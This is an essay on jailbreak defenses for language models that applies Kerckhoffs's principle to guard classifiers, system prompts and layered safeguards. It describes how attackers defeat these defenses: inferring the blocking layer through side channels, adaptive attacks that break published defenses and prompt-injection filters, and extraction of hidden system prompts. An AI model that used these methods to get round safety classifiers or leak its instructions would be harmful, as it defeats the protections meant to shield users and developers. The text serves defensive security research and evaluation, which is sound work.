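# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Secrecy in Defenses Against Jailbreaks

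## What Kerckhoffs's principle says and what it would mean for a language model

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that the users choose and can replace. Cryptographers contrast it with security through obscurity, which relies on outsiders not knowing how a system works. The principle has since spread to computer security in general. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) reads it broadly to mean that any secret in a security system is a place where the system can break, so designers should keep secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace.

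Companies that run language models keep much of their defense against misuse secret. Users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot inspect the model, its developer's instructions, or the filters around it. By cryptographers' standards, a defense is weak if it depends on keeping these things secret. But a language model is not a cipher, so applying the same standards to it requires an argument.

### Jailbreaks and the layers of a deployed system

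A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Many jailbreaks that work for one question fail for the next, but a universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. This makes it far more valuable to an attacker, who doesn't need to start again with each new question.

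Developers add other safeguards around refusal training. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for weapons advice. An input classifier may score the request before the model receives it. This is a guard classifier, usually a separate, smaller model that detects harmful text, though some developers build the detector into the main model. If the request passes, the model receives it after the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. The model may then refuse because of its training or those instructions. If it answers, an output classifier may score the answer and block it. Account monitoring is slower. The company reviews records of an account's requests and can suspend the account, sometimes after the user already has an answer.

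*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) describes the two classifiers with a simple rule. Let *m* be the model, *q* the query and *m(q)* the answer. The input classifier computes a score *f*(*q*) and the output classifier a score *g*(*m(q)*), each between 0 and 1. The user gets the answer only if each score is below its own threshold, which the developer sets. Otherwise the user gets a refusal or an empty reply. A jailbreak against the whole system therefore has to get past the input classifier and draw a useful answer from the model in a form that the output classifier also lets through. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were using layered defenses of this kind to guard their Opus 4 and GPT-5 models.

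### The requirement of 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, wrote about the French army in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). He complained that professors were recommending wartime ciphers whose key a practiced codebreaker could find in under an hour. The rest of his argument depends on the difference between a few people exchanging letters for a short time, who can use almost any ingenious trick, and an army, which needs a method that will serve all its commanders indefinitely. Those commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they must not carry any object or paper that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, connects this with the telegraph, which turned the problem of keeping one message confidential into the problem of protecting a whole communication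 system.

Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a system. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and to change it at will. The remaining three requirements are about convenience. The system must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and using it must not require mental strain or a long list of rules.

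The clause about enemy hands is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material part of a system (its tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices) and expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that if many people hold a device that must stay secret, any battle in which one of them takes part can compromise it, even if none of them is a traitor. His example came from Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. For this reason alone, he wanted the army to give up the code dictionary it was then using.

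Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later turned the requirement into a working assumption. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon gave two answers to the objection that real codebreakers often do not know it. First, uncertainty about the design can count as part of the key. If the enemy thinks that a message comes from one of three types of cipher, the choice among them is one more thing to guess, though three equally likely types add only about 1.6 bits of uncertainty. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Shannon applied this expectation even to an entirely new system that no outsider could yet suspect.

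*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) extended the idea from ciphers to computers. One of its principles for protection mechanisms, "open design", is that the design should not be secret. In 2009, the American security researcher Steven Bellovin likewise advised designers to assume that their opponents know their system in detail. He recounted that, according to a former official of the National Security Agency's computer security center, the standard assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

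### Assuming disclosure and choosing it

Bellovin's advice is to design a system as if the enemy knows it, which does not require publishing it. People who argue about jailbreak defenses easily confuse the two. The design rule concerns what a system must be able to withstand, while publication is a separate decision about what to tell people, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

A design's secrecy does not determine whether it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement. Governments commonly keep the ciphers for their classified traffic secret, though those ciphers may well remain secure if published. A company could publish every detail of a weak filter, and the filter would still fail the requirement.

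Part of the confusion goes back to Kerckhoffs, who argued both that a system must not need secrecy and that the army should give up secret methods. He urged the army to accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could pass on to anyone, and that neighboring countries could copy if they liked. He thought that officers who had learned codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give keys away. A reader may reject this argument about education and scrutiny and still accept the requirement that a system remain secure when it falls into enemy hands.

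The developer of a language model can give its own testers the weights, code and thresholds of a guard classifier and let them use these to attack it, without releasing any of them to the public. Whether the developer should release some of them is a separate question.

### Why a cipher can meet the requirement

A cipher can protect secrets even when its design is public, because all its secrecy lies in the key. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each key. He stressed that the keys the sender did not choose matter as much as the one he did, because only their existence keeps the enemy uncertain. A system with a single possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy can reverse its one transformation.

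Many modern ciphers use a 128-bit key, which is a string of 128 zeros and ones. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, and therefore the time needed to try them all. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker with a billion computers, each trying a trillion keys per second, would test 10²¹ keys per second and need roughly 11 billion years to try every key. On average, the attacker would find the right one halfway through.

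Such a key is easy to replace. It occupies 16 bytes, and a computer can generate a new one at random in well under a second. The users do have to share the new key safely, and the thief can still read old messages that he recorded under the stolen one. But the cipher, the software and the machines that run it can all stay the same. Guillot's general rule is that a designer should keep secret whatever is easiest to change if it leaks. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget that his list also requires users to be able to change the key at will.

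However, a cipher with many possible keys can still be easy to break. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the message. The 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, are far too many to try by hand. Yet people solve such ciphers as puzzles, because the encrypted text keeps the frequencies and patterns of ordinary language, which reveal the key. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave essentially one solution. (He took the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20. It is nearer 26.6, and his formula then gives 38 letters.)

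Anything that serves as a key must therefore pass three separate tests. It must be hard to guess, an attacker must not be able to work it out from the system's behavior, and it must be easy to replace. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) brought the last two tests into machine learning. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system such as an image classifier go wrong. It accepts that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if that information is easily replaceable and "nonextractable". In its example of a secret that fails, a defender adds the same random vector to everything a classifier outputs. An attacker who knows roughly what an output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that expected output from the one he observes.

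### Looking for the key in a jailbreak defense

What, then, would be the key of a chatbot's defenses? Several things are secret in practice, and each fares differently on the three tests.

The weights look like the most promising candidate for the key. Nobody will guess billions of numbers, and extracting them all through ordinary queries is very hard at the least. But an attacker only needs to know which inputs get through, and he learns a little about that from each reply. The weights are also the hardest candidate to replace, because training a new frontier model is slow and expensive. A guard classifier is smaller and so cheaper to retrain, though a new one trained on much the same data may well make many of the same mistakes. If the main model's weights leak, the surrounding layers no longer matter because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, an attacker who can run the model directly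 does not need to break the classifiers.

A developer can change a threshold in a moment, by contrast, but it is only a single number between 0 and 1. To two decimal places it has about a hundred possible values, or fewer than 7 bits. An attacker who could prepare queries with known scores would find it in seven tries by halving the interval each time. Not all of these values are usable, because a stricter threshold turns away more honest users. McKenzie and colleagues set theirs so that each defense refused 15% of harmless test queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses.

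Training data is too large for an outsider to reproduce line by line, but its subject matter is easier to guess. A classifier against biological weapons, for example, has presumably learned from text about biological weapons. Replacing the data is also more expensive than replacing the weights, because it requires collecting or generating new examples as well as retraining.

The policy text, the written rules on what the system should refuse, would make a poor key. Much of it can be guessed from common sense about what is dangerous, and anyone who keeps asking can infer its outline from the system's refusals. A developer also cannot replace it at will, because it has to forbid what is harmful, and that does not change when somebody reads the rules.

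A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. The prompt could contain anything, so guessing it word for word is hard, although guessing its gist may not be. Its weakness is that users can recover it from the model's behavior, because the prompt is part of the input in every conversation and the model generates text from its input. If a user gets the model to repeat the prompt once, its replacement is vulnerable to the same trick.

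None of these passes all three tests. Randomness drawn fresh for each query comes closer, and Carlini and colleagues count it as a legitimate secret if the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. But most deployed safeguards, as described here, are fixed functions, and in Shannon's terms a fixed function resembles the degenerate system with only one key.

In cryptography, the intended reader of a message has the key and the enemy does not. According to Shannon, that is in general the only difference between what the two know. Users of a public chatbot have no such secret to distinguish them, so the system has to tell a chemistry student from a would-be poisoner largely by what they write. A developer can check identities and give some customers wider access, which works somewhat like a key. For everyone else, the defense depends on judging the content of their requests, and anyone can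 probe that judgment by asking again.

### Levels of attacker access

"The attacker knows the system" covers a range of cases. Carlini and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, from black-box access, which ranges from seeing predicted probabilities to seeing only the predicted class. For layered defenses, McKenzie and colleagues also consider whether the attacker can tell which layer stopped the attack. The table combines these distinctions.

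| Access | What the attacker has | Can he see which layer blocked a query? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, the code and the details of the defense; he can run every part on his own machines, as often as he likes | Yes, because he can test each layer separately |
| Black-box with scores | Replies to his queries, plus a number such as a classifier's score, so he can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt | Yes, if the scores come labeled by layer |
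| Black-box with the bare answer, layer visible | An answer or a refusal, and some sign of where the refusal came from | Yes |
| Black-box with the bare answer, layer hidden | An answer or a refusal, and nothing else | No |

Papers differ in what they mean by "black-box". McKenzie and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who see only a classifier's accept-or-reject decision, and they count access to its scores as "white-box". Readers therefore need to check what the attackers saw when a paper claims that a defense held against black-box attacks.

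An attacker who can see which layer blocked a request can defeat a defense one layer at a time. In their main experiment, McKenzie and colleagues built a layered defense from openly available models and attacked it knowing which layer had blocked each request, but without seeing any scores. Their attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which the attack worked, was 71% on a set of requests about causing harm with weapons. A strong standard attack that took no account of the layers had a 0% success rate against the same defense. Part of this gap is due to the successful attack being designed for layered defenses, but that attack also relied at each stage on knowing which layer had blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues judge that hiding which component did the blocking would prevent the attack.

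It is hard to hide which component blocked a query. When the researchers wrote their paper, Claude Opus 4's programming interface reported this openly. For GPT-5, an attacker could infer it from side channels, which are clues a system gives off unintentionally. A fixed refusal message suggests a classifier, while varied wording suggests the model itself. A fast refusal suggests a component early in the pipeline. Some companies have also offered their classifiers as separate services, which lets an attacker test the filter without going through the chatbot.

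### Full knowledge, or time

One position is to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to jailbreak defenses in full. Carlini and colleagues took this position on defenses against adversarial examples. They argued for assuming that the adversary knows the defense's inner workings completely, even when he can only send queries, because it is not reasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret. A defense that holds under white-box attack also holds against attackers who know less, but the converse does not follow. The drawback is that a defense can fail such a test and still stop most of the people who try to break it in practice.

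The other position treats secrecy as one layer among several, which makes attacks take more time and money but is never the last layer. It has a respectable precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder, whose paper also lists the "work factor", a comparison between the resources needed to get around a mechanism and those of a likely attacker. The paper mentions the suggestion that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace more elaborate prevention, which is close to the idea behind account monitoring.

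Kerckhoffs rejected the view, held by some of his contemporaries, that a cipher is good enough if it takes the enemy three or four hours to break. They argued that orders in war matter for only that long, and that such a cipher is even safer to rely on if the army can change its key at will. He replied that some messages stay important much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has broken one dispatch can immediately read every later one in the same key. He called changing keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on given the accidents of a long campaign.

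Kerckhoffs's point about later dispatches closely fits a universal jailbreak, which takes a lot of work to find but very little to reuse. Unlike a code dictionary carried into the field in 1883, a guard classifier stays on the company's own servers, where the company can log attempts against it and replace it for every user at once. But anyone with an account can send a chatbot questions of his own choosing, while the enemy of 1883 had only the messages he happened to intercept. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how quickly attackers can work out a defense and how often the company replaces it. If an attacker needs a week to work out a filter that the company replaces every month, he can beat it for about three weeks in four, and for longer if the new filter shares the old one's faults.

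## Testing a defense as if the attacker knows its design

Researchers who evaluate machine learning defenses usually give the attacker the design at the start and test whether the defense still works. This leaves out the race between attackers discovering a design and defenders replacing it. The practice is older than chatbots and comes from work on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, whose attackers also adapt to the defenses they face.

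Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reviewed the first decade of that work and listed what an attacker might know about a classifier, from its training data to its final parameters. A tester who assumes the attacker knows everything is testing the worst case. They doubted that any attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals, and has some idea which changes to a picture might matter. The same holds for a guard classifier if attackers know what it is meant to block.

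### The case for assuming full knowledge

Carlini and colleagues offer little direct evidence for their view that a defense's algorithm will not stay secret, and rely mainly on the precedent of cryptography. Most of their argument is about what a test has to show.

A defense is effective only if no attack gets past it, and a few failed attacks can't show that. Researchers tuned existing attacks to existing defenses, so those attacks may fail against a new defense only because they don't fit it. Random testing doesn't help much either. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker looks for that input on purpose. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who studies the particular defense and takes whatever time the best attack requires.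 They think testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense is justified only as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner had once run such a test to show that some defenses failed even against that attacker, but in the later paper Carlini and colleagues discourage citing that test to support the practice.

The exception for small, replaceable secrets does not cover the method itself, and the defender has to justify keeping even those values secret.

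### Gradient masking

The history of image classifiers shows why a tester needs to use what he knows about a design. Most attacks on these classifiers rely on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the classifier's error would grow if that pixel changed slightly. The attacker repeats one small step many times:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₜ + *α* · *g*)

Here *x*ₜ is the current image, *g* is the direction of the gradient, *α* is the step size, and Proj moves the image back if it is too far from the original. After enough steps, the classifier often mislabels an image that looks unchanged to a person.

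A defense can make the gradient *g* useless without removing any of the images that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers call this gradient masking. The standard attack then searches without a useful direction and fails, so the defense looks strong. In effect, the defense relies on obscurity, often without its designers knowing it, because it hides information that one kind of attack needs.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described a way to attack a classifier without using its own gradient. The attacker trains a surrogate on the target's answers, uses the surrogate's gradient to alter images, and sends those images to the target. One defended classifier misclassified up to 71.25% of them. The attack stopped working when the defender had trained the classifier to withstand larger changes, so some of the robustness was real.

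In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. The designers claimed these defenses withstood attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

One of the seven defenses recoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. Its designers combined this with adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Under their own white-box attack, the classifier still labeled 80% of images correctly, but images prepared on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with white-box access can do everything that a less informed one can, so the designers should have suspected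 that their white-box attack was too weak. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the recoding step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 30%, which was worse than with adversarial training alone.

Another defense resized and padded every image at random. Its designers had said that attacking the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The rule of Carlini and colleagues may allow a defense to keep fresh randomness secret, but here that gave no protection against an attacker who knew only the distribution of the random choices.

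Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they circumvented all thirteen defenses they chose, including one whose designers had masked the gradient on purpose. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking how the new defense differed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual warning signs do not catch every case of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that masking can arise despite a designer's best efforts, since a model in training may learn to weaken the attack instead of resisting it.

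Defenses that hold up under adaptive testing still have serious drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training as one such defense, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations complained in *The Attacker Moves Second* that people who defend language models had forgotten these lessons. They observed that most papers tested a defense on a fixed list of old attacks or ran a generic attack with little computing power. They tried to break twelve published defenses, adapting their attacks to each one.

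Only two of the twelve tests concerned jailbreaks. The other ten concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against that user. Some of the same techniques work on both problems. But the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas a user targeted by prompt injection usually wants the attack to fail.

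The researchers considered attackers with white-box access, attackers who see scores, and attackers who see only the model's output. They used four methods:

- A gradient attack, adapted from the work on images, which they ran against only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposes an input, sees how the target responds, and learns from a score. This model received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
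- An automated search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, with up to 800 queries per case.
- A public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the defenses were designed to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimized protective text to the prompt, and an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 98% of harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers, failed on 100%. Among the defenses against prompt injection, MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, had an attack success rate of 2% under a fixed attack and 96% under one adapted to the defense. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tried. Two defenses built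 around a secret check also failed.

Nasr and colleagues report results for the remaining six defenses on several underlying models. The table shows the results for two of these models, each under a fixed attack and under the automated search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
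| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |

Without any defense, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Researchers who tested a new filter on this model with only the fixed attack could therefore have reported a 0% attack success rate even if the filter did nothing.

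Model Armor is the only proprietary product among the filters, so its results come closest to testing a hidden design. It held up at least as well as Protect AI and PromptGuard, but PIGuard, which is openly available, was harder to break on both models. When Model Armor protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches needed a median of 22 queries. However, the search received the filter's confidence score and verdict after each attempt, and users of a finished product may not see either. The result therefore shows that an attacker with good feedback can succeed without knowing the filter's design, but not how well he would do if he saw only a refusal.

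The competition is even more relevant to secrecy, because its organizers did not tell participants that a defense might be present. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that participants and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of a program. The best individual among those who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%, and two others did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. With PromptGuard in place, 1% to 24% of them worked, depending on the model. Participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded, which an outside attacker often cannot do.

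Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human testers and give them the details of every defense in the system, so that testers have every advantage a future attacker might have. Their study did not show that people need these details, since its participants succeeded without them. Nasr and colleagues also ask academic designers to attack their own defenses by hand and to release code that lets others try. In their view, no experiment of this kind can prove a defense robust, and designers can report only that they tried hard to break it and failed.

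The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because each test followed the original paper's procedure where possible. The gap between 98% on one benchmark and 71% on another may be due to different tasks as much as different protection.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested the jailbreak defense JBShield as if the attacker knew its design, then tried to build a better defense. As the main model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. JBShield uses these numbers to compute two scores, one for harmful content and one for resemblance to known jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. JBShield's designers had reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, even against an attack they had modified to evade it.

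Derya and Sunar gave their attacker the model's weights and everything about JBShield, including the thresholds. Their early attempts still did poorly, and an attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded 6.1% of the time. When the attack also aimed to evade the detector, it succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests, or 53.4% of the 88 for which it produced a candidate. JBShield also has a component that alters the model's internal numbers to steer it toward refusal, and with this in place the rate was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector on different amounts of data changed its thresholds, but new attacks on the recalibrated versions still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

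The replacement measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with refusal. It takes this measurement at three layers and for each of the last five tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how far these numbers lie from those of ordinary harmless prompts, *d*₊, and from those of ordinary harmful ones, *d*₋. Both distances take account of how much the numbers normally vary together. The detector flags a prompt if

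min(*d*₊, *d*₋) > *T*

where the defender chooses the threshold *T* so as to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. A jailbreak stands out because it resembles neither group. A plainly harmful request may pass the detector, and the model's own refusal training has to deal with it.

The new detector caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had produced against JBShield. They then designed an attack with full knowledge of the new detector, and it succeeded on 7% of requests. It needed 514.5 steps on average, 13 times the earlier attack's 39.6. An input that weakens refusal tends to move the 15 numbers away from those of a harmless prompt, so weakening refusal conflicts with evading the detector.

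This result is promising, but the evidence for it is narrow. The same two researchers built the defense and the attack, used only one model, and stopped each attempt after 600 steps. Most attempts ran close to that limit, although the successful ones took 181 steps on average.

### From informed attackers to uninformed ones

An attacker who knows a defense's whole design can use every attack available to one who doesn't, so the informed attacker's best attack is at least as good. Carlini and colleagues' claim that white-box robustness implies robustness against attackers with less access rests on this reasoning. However, a tester measures only the best of the attacks they tried, and an attacker who doesn't know the design may use one they left out.

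Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, raised this problem for image classifiers. A masked gradient can stop a white-box attack without affecting a black-box one, so they wanted designers to run both. The rebuilt JBShield may be another example. It missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, an older attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request without using any knowledge of this detector. The 42% counts all prompts that escaped detection, while the 7% counts only those that also got a harmful answer, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, it would be rash to assume that less informed attackers would succeed at most 7% of the time. Surviving an informed attack is good evidence that a defense will withstand weaker attackers if the tester also tried the methods they would use.

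Mahmood and colleagues tested whether nine defenses would protect image classifiers if the weights were hidden. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken four of the nine with white-box access. In Mahmood's tests, attackers could query the defended classifier and had some of its training data, which they used to build a surrogate model. Seven of the defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with no defense. Secrecy helped little in those cases, but someone attacking a commercial chatbot would rarely have its training data.

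When an attacker with full knowledge of a defense breaks it, this proves that a successful attack exists. It does not show how long an outsider would need to find one, or whether they would give up first. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study how hard each defense is to break. Outside attacks on working products, such as the UK AI Security Institute's attack on deployed guard classifiers, give more direct evidence of that difficulty.

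### How large a budget to assume

A company might object that tests giving attackers unlimited budgets misrepresent real misuse. Most people who try to get forbidden help from a chatbot lack a computing cluster and advanced training in machine learning, and they may lose their accounts before they finish. If a defense stops nearly all of them, a test result that classifies it as broken doesn't reflect most of its value.

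Nasr and colleagues reply that their assumption leaves room for defenses that rely on computational difficulty, as ciphers do. But they would not consider a defense secure in this sense if an attacker could overcome it with a few days on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Athalye and colleagues similarly said in 2018 that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

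The comparison with keys supports them. The rebuilt JBShield made attacks take thirteen times as much effort, which is equivalent to adding fewer than four bits to a cipher's key.

This reply settles whether such a defense can be called secure in the cryptographer's sense, but not whether it is worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and Carlini and colleagues ask that a defense built for security be tested against a realistic adversary. For some products, that adversary may well be someone with a free account and a few hours. A developer who relies on this assumption should state it and report the attackers' budget and knowledge together with the success rate.

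## Hidden system prompts: how they leak and what is lost

Someone with a free account and a few hours can often get a chatbot's system prompt, or at least a fair description of it. Volunteers keep public collections of these prompts, and *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) gathers 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published prompts from four of them, covering 62 companies. But a leak weakens a defense against jailbreaks only if the text helps someone get forbidden answers, and the evidence that it does is much weaker than the evidence that prompts leak.

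### Why a model gives its prompt away

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of each token as

P(*r*ₜ | *s*, *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the system prompt, *q* is the user's message, and *r*₁ to *r*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far. The prompt *s* affects every token, so the model can repeat it as well as obey it.

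Developers want the model to give the system prompt *s* more authority than the user's query *q*, but the model receives both as one stream of text and has to learn from training which parts to obey when they conflict. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, stress that the labels marking text as "system" or "user" are conventions and do not separate the two inside the model.

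Suppose a shop's chatbot has a hidden rule against discussing rival brands. An attacker who gets the model to print the rule word for word has achieved verbatim recovery. If the model only paraphrases the rule, the attacker has recovered its meaning. The attacker can also ask about ten brands, see which questions the chatbot avoids, and infer the rule without mentioning the prompt. This last method is hard to prevent because the rule works by changing the chatbot's answers, which the attacker can see.

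### What the extraction studies measured

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for its system prompt, and it printed all 6,973 tokens. They then built an automated attacker and ran it against 41 commercial models in January 2026. The attacker had 20 attempts per model and chose among 28 ways of asking, favoring those that had worked on the same model and those it had rarely tried.

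Zheng and colleagues report extracting system prompts from all 41 models. The successful conversations took 2.8 turns on average, or 4.8 for models whose weights are not public, and a single direct request was enough for 33 of the models. But the researchers did not have most of the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and required an average similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means practically the same meaning.

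Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong account every time would pass. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. About 68% of the recovered texts contained little more than the model's identity and general advice about being helpful and harmless. Only xAI's Grok produced its prompt verbatim.

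Some of the models may also have had no hidden prompt to recover. Zheng and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies, and a company's chatbot may have a prompt that its programming interface lacks. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for instance, updates to the prompt in the company's apps do not apply to its programming interface. Some of the generic texts may therefore reflect what a model learned in training.

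The results look stronger where the researchers could check them. Their text for Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published, and their text for one part of Claude Code scored 0.94 against a copy taken from the program's files. They also tested two coding tools whose prompts anyone can find in the source code. The score was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. In a controlled test on Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked for the prompt reached 0.80, while the full system reached 0.89 after ten attempts. (These scores compare meaning, so 0.67 does not mean that the attacker recovered two-thirds of the text.)

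In a study they call Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues could check for leaks because they planted the secret themselves. They gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. An attempt counted as successful only if a reply contained an exact copy of the code.

The agent got the code from 296 models, which is 82% of the list, or 86% of the models it could reach with text. In most of the successful conversations, the agent sent only one message. The remaining models were much harder, and in one late phase, about 2,700 conversations produced a single success.

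Fifty models did not reveal the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 did, which suggests that developers are getting better at training models to protect such secrets. An exception is GPT-5.4, which revealed the code although the earlier GPT-5 did not. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also warn that a model that resisted their attempts is not necessarily secure, and that a model might protect a real password differently from a meaningless code.

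Prompt extraction is common in customized chatbots too. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) examined 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that 92.2% were vulnerable to extraction. In their brief summary of the study, they do not report how success was tested, how many queries were used, or whether the extracted prompts were checked against the real ones, so this percentage is not directly comparable with the other two.

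### Defenses against leakage

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Das and colleagues ran the same fixed queries with and without such an instruction, and counted an extraction as successful if its similarity to the real prompt was at least 0.9. Without the instruction, the success rate for GPT-4.1 was between 29% and 80%, depending on the query and the collection of prompts. The instruction reduced it to zero. On Gemma-2, a small open model, the rate stayed between 65% and 75%.

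Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit on four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A simple instruction lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68, and a longer one that described the known extraction techniques lowered it to 0.59. Their measure counts partial recovery, which explains some of the difference. Their attacker could also change its approach after a refusal. Testing against a fixed list of attacks probably made the instructions look more effective than they were, as it did with the defenses in the previous section.

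An output filter compares the model's answer with the system prompt and blocks the answer if the two share too much text. Das and colleagues tested one on 45 combinations of model, prompt collection and query. The attack success rate stayed below 8% in 42 of them and reached 32% in the worst case. Such a filter works against copying, but a paraphrase or translation can reveal the same instructions while sharing few words with the prompt.

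Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, try to detect the attempt before the model answers. Their system, AdvGuard, works in three stages:

- A classifier scores each query by itself and blocks obvious attempts to extract the prompt.
- The system links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one from the same session, if the two are similar enough. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and looks for groups with unusually high totals.
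- A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups, because a person revising an essay also sends many similar requests. If it judges the group to be an attack, the system blocks the session.

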